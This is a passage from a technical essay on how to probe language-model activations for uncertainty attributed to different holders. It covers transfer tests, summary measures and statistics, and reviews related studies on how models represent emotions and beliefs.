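The speaker's direction is therefore a + c and Maria's is a − c. If c is zero, they are the same. Otherwise their cosine similarity shows how much they have in common. The product of the two directions is |a|² − |c|², and if a and c are at right angles, each direction has a squared length of |a|² + |c|². This gives

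cosine = (|a|² − |c|²) / (|a|² + |c|²)

If a has length 2 and c has length 1, the cosine is 0.6. If the lengths are equal, the cosine is 0, so a probe for one holder's uncertainty carries no information about the other's. If c is longer than a, the cosine is negative, and the speaker's probe tends to rank Maria's sentences in the wrong order.

When a and c are not at right angles, the sign still depends on which is longer, but the two directions differ in length. In the extreme case where a equals c, the speaker's direction is 2a and Maria's is zero, so the model represents only the speaker's uncertainty.

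*Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) applies almost the same decomposition to 929 neurons from six monkeys that chose between two gambles, one on each side of a screen. A gamble's value corresponds to the degree of uncertainty, and its side corresponds to the holder. The value directions for left and right differed more than expected from noise in all five brain regions, though the cosine between them was still above zero in four. Whether a gamble came first or second made no detectable difference to how the neurons represented its value while it was on screen. The representation of a quantity can therefore depend on one property of its "holder" without detectably depending on another.

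Johnston and colleagues also used the sizes of the shared and interacting parts to predict how often a classifier trained on left-hand gambles would misclassify right-hand ones. The predictions nearly matched the errors of a real classifier, which is a good reason to trust the algebra. However, their formula for the cosine can't be negative, because it assumes a separate random disturbance in each cell. Such disturbances add as much to a as to c, so c can't end up longer than a.

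### When the order is right and the accuracy is 50%

The vector b drops out of both uncertainty directions, but it still affects a probe's output. Suppose that activations have only three numbers, with a = (2, 0, 0), b = (1, 0, 0), c = (0, 1, 0) and m = 0. A simple probe for the speaker uses her uncertainty direction, (2, 1, 0), as its weights and puts the threshold halfway between her two outputs, at 2:

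| Sentence | Activation | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am unsure" | (3, 1, 0) | 7 | Unsure |
| "I am certain" | (−1, −1, 0) | −3 | Certain |
| "Maria is unsure" | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | Certain |
| "Maria is certain" | (−3, 1, 0) | −5 | Certain |

The probe is right about Maria half the time, no better than guessing, although it gives her "unsure" sentence a higher output than her "certain" one. Her outputs are centred on −2 and the speaker's on 2. This shift of 4 is larger than the distance of 3 between Maria's midpoint and each of her outputs. If the first number in b were below 0.75, the same probe would make no mistakes. A probe trained on Maria makes the opposite error and classifies both of the speaker's sentences as unsure.

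One remedy is to ignore the threshold and score only the order of the outputs, usually with *AUC*, the share of pairs of one unsure and one certain sentence in which the unsure one gets the higher output. Guessing gives 0.5, and Maria's sentences in the table give 1. The other remedy is to centre the activations by subtracting each holder's average activation from the activations for sentences about that holder. Maria's outputs then become 3 and −3, the threshold becomes 0, and the accuracy rises to 100%.

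In *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, Bi and Zhou (2020) compared decoding with and without centring in small artificial networks trained to act at a particular time and place. They fitted a decoder for elapsed time on trials at one location and tested it on trials at others. Without centring, the errors depended on the angle between the networks' directions for time and place, and on how strongly time and place interacted. After centring, the errors still depended on the interaction but hardly on the angle. This matches the formula, in which centring removes b and leaves c.

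Centring requires the same mix of degrees for every holder. If 90% of Maria's sentences were unsure, her average would contain most of her uncertainty direction, and subtracting it would remove part of what the probe is meant to read. Centring can also remove a real difference between holders. If readers think that "I am unsure" conveys more uncertainty than "Maria is unsure", which the rating study can test, the probe's outputs ought to be higher for the speaker. A monitor in use also has to assess one message at a time, often with no information about whose uncertainty it contains and so which average to subtract, so accuracy without centring is a better guide to how it would perform.

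### Training on one holder and testing on the rest

Training a separate probe on each of the template dataset's four holder entries and testing every probe on all four produces a 4×4 matrix of scores. The four diagonal scores come from new questions about the holder the probe was trained on, and the other twelve measure transfer to a different holder.

A transfer score is hard to interpret without the diagonal score for the holder being tested. An AUC of 0.80 on Maria's sentences is nearly complete transfer if a probe trained on her sentences reaches 0.82, but a large loss if that probe reaches 0.99. Transfer can also differ by direction. If the model represents only the speaker's uncertainty, a probe trained on Maria's sentences has no signal to fit, and its weights come from noise.

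The arrangement of high and low scores can show what the holders have in common:

| Transfer works only between | What the probes probably depend on |
|---|---|
| The user as "I" and the user as "you" | Who the holder is |
| The user as "I" and the model as "I" | The pronoun |
| The user as "I" and Maria, and the user as "you" and the model as "I" | The turn |

Scores well below 0.5 are also informative. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from 726 neurons while 21 people played a game in which they chased prey around a screen. A classifier trained to tell whether the player's avatar was on the left or the right was 73% accurate for the prey that the player went on to catch and 32% accurate for the other prey. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent the other prey's position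 along a reversed axis, which corresponds to a negative cosine here.

But positions in a chase may not be independent. If the abandoned prey tends to be on the opposite side from the player, a classifier that reads only the player's position will score below 50% on the prey. A text dataset can have the same problem. In "I am certain and Maria is unsure" and its swapped version, the holders are in opposite states, so a probe that reads only the speaker's uncertainty is always wrong about Maria. Adding sentences in which both are certain or both are unsure prevents this.

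A probe trained on all four holders at once can appear to have found a shared uncertainty representation when there is none. Suppose the model has a separate uncertainty direction for each holder, and the four directions are orthogonal. A probe that sums them will work for every holder, even though the holders share nothing. A probe trained on only three holders will fail on the fourth, because the sum of three directions contains no information about the fourth.

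Leaving one holder out also has an advantage over training on one holder at a time, because averaging over three holders cancels much of what is specific to each. With four holders, the formula replaces s·c with an individual vector for each holder, and these four vectors add up to zero. Suppose a has length 2 and the individual vectors have length 1, are at right angles to a and are equally far apart. A probe trained on one holder then has a cosine of 0.73 with another holder's direction, while a probe trained on three has a cosine of 0.81 with the fourth holder's direction. If probes succeed when one holder is left out but transfer weakly between single holders, this suggests a shared representation with large individual differences.

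### Training on two cells and testing on the reversed ones

Researchers can recreate the flaw in the forum-and-news data by training a probe only on "I am unsure" and "Maria is certain", then testing it on "I am certain" and "Maria is unsure".

Half the difference between the two training cells is a + b, so a simple probe uses that as its weights. Half the difference between "Maria is unsure" and "I am certain" is a − b. The product of the two is

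(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe gives the higher output to the unsure sentence if a is longer than b, and to the speaker's sentence if b is longer. In the second case, accuracy can drop from 100% in training to 0% in the test. The interaction raises or lowers both test outputs together. When it is large enough, the probe classifies both sentences as certain or both as unsure, as a probe that tracks only one holder would.

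An accuracy of 0% therefore means that the difference between holders is larger than the difference between degrees. The activations may still contain a good representation of uncertainty, as Farquhar and colleagues found for film reviews when their methods picked up a more prominent feature. Training a second probe on all four cells shows whether they do. The researcher can also add sentences from the missing cells a few at a time and record what percentage is needed before the probe gets the reversed cells right. If 2% is enough, a small addition to an existing training set may fix a monitor, but if it takes 40%, the data probably need rebuilding.

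In the three-number example, the probe trained on the two cells has weights of (3, 0, 0) and a threshold of 0. It outputs −3 for "I am certain" and 3 for "Maria is unsure", so it classifies both correctly. Probes on the same activations thus score 100% on the reversed cells but 50% on plain transfer from the speaker to Maria, so either test alone would be misleading.

### Reading the holder and the interaction

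A probe can also be trained to tell the speaker from Maria in the unsure sentences and then tested on the certain ones. By the same algebra as before, its direction is b + u·c. If b and c are at right angles, the cosine between the directions for the two degrees is (|b|² − |c|²) / (|b|² + |c|²). This test is easy to pass because "I" and "Maria" are different words, so b is likely to be long. If b has length 5 and a and c each have length 1, the cosine is 0.92 for the holder and 0 for uncertainty. A stable representation of the holder is therefore no evidence that the holders share a representation of uncertainty.

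A third kind of probe tests for the interaction itself by separating "I am unsure" and "Maria is certain" from "I am certain" and "Maria is unsure". A linear probe can do this only if c is not zero. A model that tracks who is unsure in a text with two holders should show some interaction. But the probe's score needs to be compared with that of a probe for a meaningless XOR, as in the test of pronoun and turn.

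The length of c is harder to measure because noise makes the estimate of c nonzero even when the true c is zero. One solution is to split the questions into two halves, estimate c from each, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average the dot product equals |c|². Johnston and colleagues used a distance measure that avoids the same bias.

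### Two summary measures from neuroscience

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) is the usual source for two measures of whether a representation generalizes to new conditions. The paper reports that both brain areas represented several variables in a form that generalizes, and that the same activity was also high-dimensional. In terms of the bridge grid, a and c can both be substantial at once.

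*Cross-condition generalization performance*, or CCGP, is a classifier's average accuracy on combinations not seen in training. Crossing the four holders with the two degrees gives eight cells, four unsure and four certain. The researcher trains the classifier on three unsure and three certain cells, tests it on the remaining two, and repeats this for all 16 possible choices.

These 16 splits include two kinds of test. In four of them, both test cells have the same holder, so the classifier has never seen that holder. In the other twelve, the test cells have different holders, such as "I am unsure" and "Maria is certain". The training data then contain "I" only with certainty and "Maria" only with uncertainty, which makes this a milder form of the reversed-cell test. A classifier can do well on one kind of split and badly on the other, so the two averages should be reported separately. With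 only two holders, CCGP is the average of two transfer tests and two reversed-cell tests. In the three-number example, that average is 75%, which matches none of the four results.

The *parallelism score* measures whether the difference between the unsure and certain conditions has the same direction for different holders. The researcher pairs each unsure cell with a certain one, takes the difference for each pair, and averages the cosines between the differences. With four cells on each side, there are 24 possible pairings, and the score is the highest average among them.

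Taking the highest cosine across pairings is a problem when the cells have an obvious pairing. In the earlier three-number example, pairing each holder's own cells gives a cosine of 0.6. Pairing "I am unsure" with "Maria is certain" and "Maria is unsure" with "I am certain" gives differences of (6, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), whose cosine is 1. The parallelism score is therefore 1, although the holders' uncertainty directions are not parallel. For a study of holders, the same-holder pairing is the one to report.

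Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both measures to 11 Llama and Qwen models. The models were given nonsense words such as "baf", answered "left" or "right", and then received the correct answer and a reward. The correct answer to every word reversed at unannounced points. A model that had inferred the hidden rule could switch its answers to the other words too after one mistake.

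In sessions where models did this better than chance, the hidden rule had a CCGP of 0.85 across words and a parallelism score of 0.50, compared with 0.75 and 0.41 in the other sessions. Directions with a parallelism score of only 0.5 can therefore support quite good transfer. Classifiers for the most recent word scored about 0.99 in both kinds of session, so this surface feature was easy to decode whether or not the model performed above chance. The same is probably true of the surface difference between "I" and "Maria".

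Some of the difference between sessions may come from model size. Larger models worked out the rule more often and also tended to represent it more regularly, and Zeng and Wang shuffled the session labels across all the models to test for significance. Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained models only to make these directions more parallel, without rewarding any particular answer, and the share of sessions with successful inference rose from 16% to 43%. The task did not involve uncertainty or who holds it, but the result makes it more plausible that this kind of geometry affects what a model does.

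### New words, depths and turns

A probe trained on "I am unsure" may work on "Maria is unsure" only because both contain the word "unsure". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The labels have no meaning, so a high score reflects the probe's capacity to memorize.

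The bridge template has nine expressions, from "sure it was" to "unsure which it was". The researcher can assign each one a random label that stays the same for all holders, train a probe on the speaker and test it on Maria. If the random labels transfer as well as the real ones, transfer with familiar expressions isn't evidence of an uncertainty representation. Random labels can't transfer to an expression that is new to the probe, so an accuracy above 50% on the real labels is stronger evidence there. It therefore makes sense to change the holder as well in the template dataset's hardest test, where the question and the wording are both new.

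Even that test doesn't fully rule out the possibility that the probe detects only words. "Torn" and "undecided" have similar meanings, so their activations may be similar before the model has connected either word to a person. A probe that detects such words would pass, and would fail only on texts where the words alone don't determine the label, such as the two-holder sentences.

Another test varies embedding depth. A probe for Maria's uncertainty that was trained on plain sentences should give about the same output for "Tom believes Maria is unsure of the bridge's age" and "Tom suspects Maria is unsure of the bridge's age". If the output is higher with "suspects", the probe is adding up all the uncertainty in the sentence, regardless of who holds it or what it concerns. The cleanest test across turns is again to move "Maria is unsure" from the user's turn to the assistant's, since moving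 "I am unsure" would also change the holder.

### Why a shared representation might not show up

The researcher may be reading the wrong layer. In Zeng and Wang's experiment, the lower layers already identified the words, but the hidden rule became clearer towards the top of the model. A representation of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the holder might also appear only after several layers, since the model first has to connect "unsure" with Maria. Picking the layer with the best transfer score would inflate the result, so the layer should be chosen using questions left out of the final test.

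The token can also be wrong for only one holder. If the model carries the speaker's uncertainty to the final full stop but not Maria's, the diagonal score for Maria will be low there and higher at the word "unsure".

The template dataset also has only 300 training sentences for each holder, so the estimated directions are noisy. If the noise in each estimate is as long as the true direction, the cosine between two estimates of the same direction will be about 0.5 rather than 1. Researchers can measure this *noise ceiling*, the highest cosine the noise allows, by estimating the speaker's direction twice, from separate halves of the questions. If the ceiling is 0.5, a cosine of 0.45 between the speaker's direction and Maria's is close to the maximum. Johnston and colleagues calculated their ceiling by repeatedly resampling the same trials. Those samples share some of their noise, so the ceiling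 is probably somewhat too high.

Two directions at right angles may still be related by a linear transformation. Chericoni and colleagues found little overlap between the neural activity patterns for the player and for the prey, but a linear transformation of one predicted 29% of the variation in the other on held-out positions. Between the two prey, it predicted 85%. This test would be less informative for a single scale of uncertainty, because a rotation can always turn one line into another. It would be more informative with more dimensions, for example if the same transformation had to match how uncertain the holders are, which way they lean and why they are uncertain.

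### From results to conclusions

In this table, "high" means close to the diagonal score for the holder being tested:

| Result | Likely explanation | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC between all holders, including in new wordings | A shared representation of uncertainty | Similar meanings of the uncertainty words |
| High AUC within each holder, about 0.5 between them | A separate representation for each holder | Too little data |
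| Probes work for the speaker but not for Maria, even after training on Maria | Only the speaker's uncertainty is represented | The wrong token for Maria |
| High AUC between holders, but accuracy near 50% | A shared direction with a shift | The sentences convey different degrees for different holders |
| AUC well below 0.5 between holders | Opposed directions | One holder is always certain when the other is unsure |
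| High AUC between holders in familiar wordings only | The probe has learned particular words | One odd expression in the test set |
| High AUC between holders, but near 0% on reversed cells | A shared representation that is weaker than the difference between holders | A training method that favours the larger feature |
| High AUC only within certain groups of holders | Pronoun, turn or identity matters | Extra formatting in one turn |
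| Low AUC everywhere, including the diagonal | No conclusion | The wrong layer or token, or too little data |

Real results will often fall between the rows. If the AUC is 0.75 between the speaker and Maria but 0.95 on the diagonal, the most likely explanation is a shared part plus a considerable interaction. The lengths of a and c describe that better than the label "shared" or "separate".

### Chance levels and error bars

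Shuffling the labels shows what score to expect from a probe with no information. Chericoni and colleagues did this for their transfer tests, and Zeng and Wang did it for ordinary decoding. For CCGP and the parallelism score, Zeng and Wang instead shuffled the numbers within each condition's activations separately, which keeps the same values but destroys any direction the conditions share.

A better variation for the bridge grid would be to shuffle the numbers in each of Maria's activations, using the same random order every time, and leave the speaker's activations unchanged. A probe retrained on Maria's shuffled activations works exactly as well as before, but any relation between her uncertainty direction and the speaker's is gone. If the speaker's probe transfers no better to Maria's original activations than to her shuffled ones, the two holders' activations have nothing in common that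 the probe can use.

Error bars have to reflect the number of questions as well as the number of sentences, and the hardest cell of the template dataset has 200 sentences but only 10 questions. With n sentences per question and a correlation of r between them, the variance of an average score increases by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)·r

If r is 0.2, the factor is 4.8, and the 200 sentences give about as much information as 42 independent ones. An accuracy of 80% then has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 5.5 points if the researcher wrongly treats every sentence as independent. Rotating the held-out questions until all 40 have been used for testing reduces the margin to about 6 points.

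The simplest way to get such error bars is a *cluster bootstrap*. A program draws 40 questions at random from the 40, allowing repeats, keeps all the sentences for each question it draws, and recalculates the scores. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Zeng and Wang resampled whole sessions in the same way. Each round should include both the transfer score and the diagonal score, because the difference between them matters and both depend on the same questions.

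To test significance with only 10 test questions, the researcher can subtract the probe's average output for Maria's certain sentences from its average for her unsure ones, separately for each question. If the probe had no information about Maria, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The 10 differences have 1,024 possible combinations of signs, so the probability that all 10 are positive would be about 0.001.

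A claim that transfer is complete needs an equivalence test, like the one for the ratings. If the transfer score is 3 points below the diagonal score with a margin of 6, the true loss could be zero or as large as 9 points, so the claim would pass only if a loss that large were acceptable.

Testing many combinations produces some successes by luck. Twelve transfer scores in each of 32 layers make 384 tests, and about 19 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no information transferred. Choosing one layer and one position beforehand avoids most of this. Three wordings are too few for a meaningful error bar, so showing the result for each one is better. These intervals also don't cover differences between models. A claim about language models in general would require repeating the whole analysis in several models and counting each model as one observation.

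## What have experiments inside models shown about mental states and their holders?

The experiments closest to a dataset that crosses degree of uncertainty with who holds it concern emotions and beliefs. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported how their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the emotions of two speakers when each speaker's emotion varies independently. Two papers from July 2026 describe how smaller models keep a character's belief separate from the facts. None of the three studies varies how sure a speaker or character is, so they offer methods and predictions for a study of uncertainty but no results about it.

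### Two speakers with independent emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 emotion words, including "skeptical" and "self-confident" but not "uncertain". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. They then removed the main ways in which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

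In one check, which was close to a perfect minimal pair, a user writes that he feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The prompts differ in one digit, but in the later layers the reading for "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose, a difference that a detector for frightening words would not have shown.

For the two-holder experiment, a model wrote dialogues between a human and an AI assistant. Each had a randomly chosen emotion, which had to be clear from the wording without being named, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. Since one speaker's emotion gave no information about the other's, the researchers could calculate separate directions for each speaker's emotion in each speaker's turns:

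| | Read in the human's turns | Read in the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets of "present speaker" directions were very similar, and so were the two sets of "other speaker" directions. But for any one emotion, the present-speaker and other-speaker directions were nearly at right angles. A probe trained to detect the human's anger in the human's turns should therefore also detect the assistant's anger in the assistant's turns, but not the human's anger in the assistant's turns.

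The model seems to sort emotions by their relation to whoever is speaking, much as Othello-GPT sorts pieces into "mine" and "yours". The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, both in plain transcripts and in dialogues that the assistant told as a story, so it doesn't depend on the user and assistant roles.

Noise alone can't explain the right angles, because it would have made the two present-speaker sets look unrelated too.

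A better objection is that the two kinds of probe rely on different evidence. The present speaker's emotion shows in the words the model is processing, while the other speaker's emotion comes from earlier turns. The present-speaker directions might therefore represent an emotional tone of voice, and the other-speaker directions might represent information retained from earlier turns or a prediction. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the other-speaker directions also seem to contain how the present speaker might react, which is some evidence for the latter. A template dataset could test this objection by having one person report both states, as in "I am unsure and you are certain", so that neither state comes from an earlier turn.

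The directions from the stories, which mixed first-person and third-person narration, were closer to the present-speaker set than to the other-speaker set. Story characters therefore seem to share directions with the present speaker. If uncertainty works the same way, a probe trained on "I am unsure" would transfer more easily to "Maria is unsure" than to the uncertainty of whoever spoke in the previous turn.

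### A probe that passed its test and failed on ordinary text

The emotion directions mostly follow whatever emotion matters for the next few words. They don't stay active throughout a conversation to record how one character feels. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to train a probe that would read a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. They built dialogues of five kinds, each with an opening that described a character's emotional state, and trained one classifier on all five to choose between 15 emotions. These were its scores on the 10% of the data that they had held out:

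| Kind of dialogue | Accuracy (chance is 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| The character expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| The character hides it | 76.0% |
| It goes unexpressed in talk about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| It goes unexpressed while the character writes a story | 76.0% |
| It goes unexpressed while the character discusses other people | 82.6% |

Even the lowest score is almost six times chance, which is a success by the usual standard. But when the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

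The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues, so they shared the same quirks. The bridge templates carry the same risk, even with new questions and a new wording in the test set. An easy check is to run an uncertainty probe over ordinary documents and read the passages where its output is highest. If those passages have nothing to do with uncertainty, a high score on the grid should count for much less.

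The model may still keep a lasting record of a character's emotion despite this result. Even a real detector for hidden emotion might rarely respond to ordinary documents, because few of them first describe a feeling that the character then conceals. The researchers suggest that any such record may be nonlinear, or that the model may store it at earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed.

Another of their experiments supports retrieval. They wrote 16 scenarios of the form "Person A is [one emotion] but Person B is [another]", each followed by a statement that mentioned both people again. When the text returned to a person, the reading for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's stayed low. The model had connected each emotion with the right person, which is called *binding*.

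### Why adding up the parts loses track of who is unsure

Binding is difficult if a model has to describe two holders in a single activation. Take the formula for the bridge grid, in which m is the overall average, a the effect of the degree, b the effect of the holder and c their interaction. Suppose that the activation at the final full stop is the sum of what the two halves of a sentence contribute:

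"I am certain and Maria is unsure": (m − a + b − c) + (m + a − b − c) = 2m − 2c

"I am unsure and Maria is certain": (m + a + b + c) + (m − a − b + c) = 2m + 2c

The effects of degree and holder cancel in both sentences. If c is zero, the two sums are identical, so no probe can identify from them who is unsure. The model would then have the same limitation as a classifier that only counts words.

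The interaction that makes binding possible also makes the holders' uncertainty directions differ. To see how much one costs the other, let each holder's direction have length 1, and let a and c be at right angles. A probe that reads along the speaker's direction then sees a gap of 2 × cosine between Maria's unsure and certain sentences, compared with 2 for the speaker's own. The distance between the two sums above is 4 times the length of c, or 4√((1 − cosine)/2):

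| Cosine between the holders' directions | Gap for Maria, read with the speaker's probe | Distance between the swapped sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.83 |

Lowering the cosine between two directions from 1 to 0.8 reduces transfer by a fifth and provides 45% of the separation that perpendicular directions would have. Partly overlapping directions are therefore a good compromise, which is how Johnston and colleagues interpret the value directions in their monkeys. A monkey needs to know which side the better gamble is on, but it also benefits from judging both sides on a common scale.

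A language model can avoid this compromise in a way that a brain may not be able to. As Sofroniew and colleagues point out when they compare Claude with biological networks, the model keeps the activations for every earlier token and can consult them through attention. The information that Maria is unsure can stay at the words about Maria until the text returns to her. Her uncertainty and the speaker's could then use the same direction at different tokens, with no interaction.

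A small interaction at the word "unsure" isn't evidence that a model confuses the holders. In a text about Maria and Tom, the added sentence "Then she walked across the bridge" mentions Maria again, and "she" is a promising token at which to read the model's activations.

### How models look back for a belief

Work on beliefs shows in more detail how this retrieval could happen. It began with the question of whether models represent beliefs. In 2024, Zhu, Zhang and Wang showed that a linear probe can decode the beliefs of self and others from a model's activations, and that altering those activations changes the model's performance on tasks about beliefs.

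In 2025, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues described a mechanism in Llama-3-70B that they call a *lookback*. In one of their stories, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model gives each character, object and drink an internal mark that records its order. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their two marks together as an address for the drink's mark, looks back to that place and retrieves "coffee". It uses a separate lookback, which researchers understand less well, to account for what each character could see.

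In this mechanism, the holder is part of the address the model uses to look up the state. A similar mechanism for uncertainty would look up "unsure" at Maria's address. But that address may encode "the first person mentioned" rather than "Maria", which is another reason to include both orders of names in every cell.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, ask what happens at either end of such a lookup. Their basic text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the two sentences in random order. The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". Every text contains both colours, so the model can't succeed by copying the only colour mentioned, and the random order shows whether it just repeats the last one.

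Their method, *distributed alignment search*, looks for a small set of directions that controls the answer. It copies the part of an activation along those directions from one prompt (the donor) into another and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the directions, but not the model, until the copy changes the answer as intended. For example, if copying a small part from a "red" prompt changes the answer from "blue" to "red", that part controls the colour. The researchers then test the directions on new items and compare them with random directions.

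### One place for the value, another for the choice of holder

Steele and colleagues found two separate parts. The first, which they call the *value slot*, holds the colour, and it stores "blue" in much the same way whether the cup really is blue or Anna only believes it is. Directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief changed the answer about reality almost as well. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, the transfer between belief and reality was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B.

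An ordinary linear probe, however, classified the same colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 100% accuracy as coming from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. The two results are compatible because the word "blue" comes after "Anna believes", so its activation contains traces of those words, but the part of the activation that controls the answer doesn't depend on them. A probe at the word "unsure" could probably identify Maria as the holder from the same kind of trace.

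The other part is the *router*, which sits at the last token of the question and determines which colour the model reads out. To test whether the router itself contains a colour, the researchers copied it from questions about a different object and colour. Suppose Anna believes that the cup is blue, the cup is really red, and the model completes "The cup is" with "red", as it usually did. The researchers then copy in a small part of the activation from a question about someone's belief that a hat is green. The answer changed to "blue", which is Anna's belief about the cup. It would have changed to "green" if the copied part contained a colour. The result was the same in every case and every model tested.

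The router for belief and the router for reality are nearly at right angles, and neither substitutes well for the other. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief router cut accuracy on questions about the belief from 95.6% to 0%, and deleting the reality router cut accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Deleting random directions made almost no difference. These results are stronger evidence than the copying alone because they show that the model relies on these directions even when nothing has been inserted.

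One control failed in the Qwen models. Copying a belief router into a question that already asked about a belief should have changed nothing, but it sometimes disrupted a correct answer. The researchers attribute this to donor contexts that don't quite fit such questions.

The main limitation for a study of holders is that these routers select between a character's belief and reality, not between two characters' beliefs. In these experiments, no other character disagrees with Anna about the cup. "In reality" works somewhat like a statement by the narrator, so the comparison is closer to Maria versus the speaker than to Maria versus Tom.

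Experiments on nested beliefs come closest to crossing uncertainty with its holder. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions for the value of a plain belief also controlled the value in "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", at 90% of their own range. In Qwen2.5-14B, the nested belief had a separate router that didn't work for a plain belief. The value therefore seems to stay in the same place as beliefs become more deeply nested, while the way it is selected changes. Each half of this result comes from a single model, and the researchers call it preliminary.

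The router for "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in the one model where the researchers tested it. Those verbs express different degrees of certainty, so the choice of whose view to read may not depend on how certain the holder is. But the questions were only about colour, so a model could answer them without tracking how certain anyone was.

The researchers also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that follow from what a character saw. If Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but did not see it repainted red, she should believe it is blue. The two kinds of belief largely share a value slot, with transfers between 0.74 and 0.97 in models without instruction training. Similarly, "Maria is unsure" states uncertainty, while "all Maria knows is that it is one of ten bridges" implies it. If these also share a slot, a probe trained on uncertainty words could work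 on sentences that describe only evidence.

### From one belief to nine kinds of context

Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), applies the same approach to nine kinds of context in which a thing can differ from reality, including a painting, a dream, the past, a belief, reported speech and "Possibly, the cup is green". Directions that select the value in one kind of context also worked for the others. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, the average transfer was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B, all above the 0.7 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

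The researchers say this is compatible with the separate routers for belief and reality, because the sharing is among departures from reality, while the separation is between a departure and reality itself. They say it is still open in general whether two departures, such as Maria's view and Tom's view, have separate routers when they compete in one text. The evidence so far favours separate routers, because those for "used to believe" and "believes" didn't work for each other.

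The study also includes a factorial design, but it crosses object with context rather than holder with degree of uncertainty. At the word for the object, adding an effect of the object to an effect of the context accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation in the activations, leaving at most 8% for an interaction and everything else. Several large models still kept track of 16 stated values, for eight objects in two contexts each, without ever swapping them. One would expect this if models look values up when asked instead of combining them all in advance.

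Experiments on small models show why a late reading could miss the binding. In scenes with two objects, the target's colours were only slightly easier to read at the target's later mention than the other object's colours were, by 7 percentage points in Qwen and 9 in Pythia. The difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

The model stores "green" under a "possibly" context, somewhat as it stores a colour under "in the painting". But when Maria is unsure of the bridge's age, her uncertainty might be a value stored under Maria, as a colour would be, or a context under which the bridge's age is stored. This ambiguity doesn't arise with colours. A probe for the degree of uncertainty would need to read the stored value in the first case and something like a router in the second.

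One exception involves uncertainty directly. When a text contained both what a character believes and what she "might believe", models mostly gave the actual belief for both. Accuracy on "might believe" ranged from 4% to 62%, although the same models were nearly perfect on "used to believe" and "no longer believes". Steele and colleagues conclude that the models treat the possible belief as the actual one.

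The test items may partly explain this result. If a text has established that Anna believes the cup is red, it is odd to add that she might believe it is blue, much like Yalcin's "It is raining and it might not be raining". A model that answers with the established belief may be trying to resolve this contradiction. A fairer item would leave Anna's actual belief open, then ask whether, according to the text, she believes the cup is blue or only might believe it.

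### What the results predict for uncertainty

The techniques carry over without any assumption about how models represent uncertainty. A researcher can compare probes by turn, read later mentions and copy small parts of activations whatever the state is. The findings carry over only as predictions, and each could fail for its own reason:

| Measured for emotion or belief | Conjecture for uncertainty | Why it might be wrong |
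|---|---|---|
| Two speakers' emotions share a direction when each is speaking | A probe for the user's "I am unsure" works on the assistant's "I am unsure" | An emotion colours a whole turn, but one word can carry uncertainty |
| The other speaker's emotion has a different direction | The same probe, read in the assistant's turn, ignores the user's earlier uncertainty | Both speakers may be discussing the same open question |
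| A person's emotion returns when the text mentions the person again | The holder's uncertainty is readable at a later "she" | People have one prominent mood but can be sure of one thing and unsure of another |
| Belief and reality share a value slot | "Unsure" uses the same directions for every holder | Degrees form a scale, while the colours were separate alternatives |
| A router selects belief or reality | A router selects Maria or Tom | The experiments had no competing believers |

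The third row points to a difference between emotion and uncertainty. "Maria is sad" involves only a person and a state, but "Maria is unsure whether the bridge was built before 1900" also involves a proposition. If she is also certain that the door is green, the model has to bind the person, the degree of certainty and the proposition, as it does with Carla, the cup and the coffee. A dataset with one proposition per text can't test whether the model can do this.

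None of these predictions covers the model's internal uncertainty. The assistant's emotions in the dialogues were scripted, and the belief texts are about characters. The closest evidence concerns Claude's upcoming reply. For eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the reply's, readings at the end of the user's message correlated with those in the reply at 0.59, while readings at the colon just before the reply correlated at 0.87. A monitor for the model's hesitation might therefore work better at that colon than in the user's text. But the work on verbal uncertainty shows that how an answer will sound is separate from whether the model is sure of it.

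### Swap the holder and keep the degree

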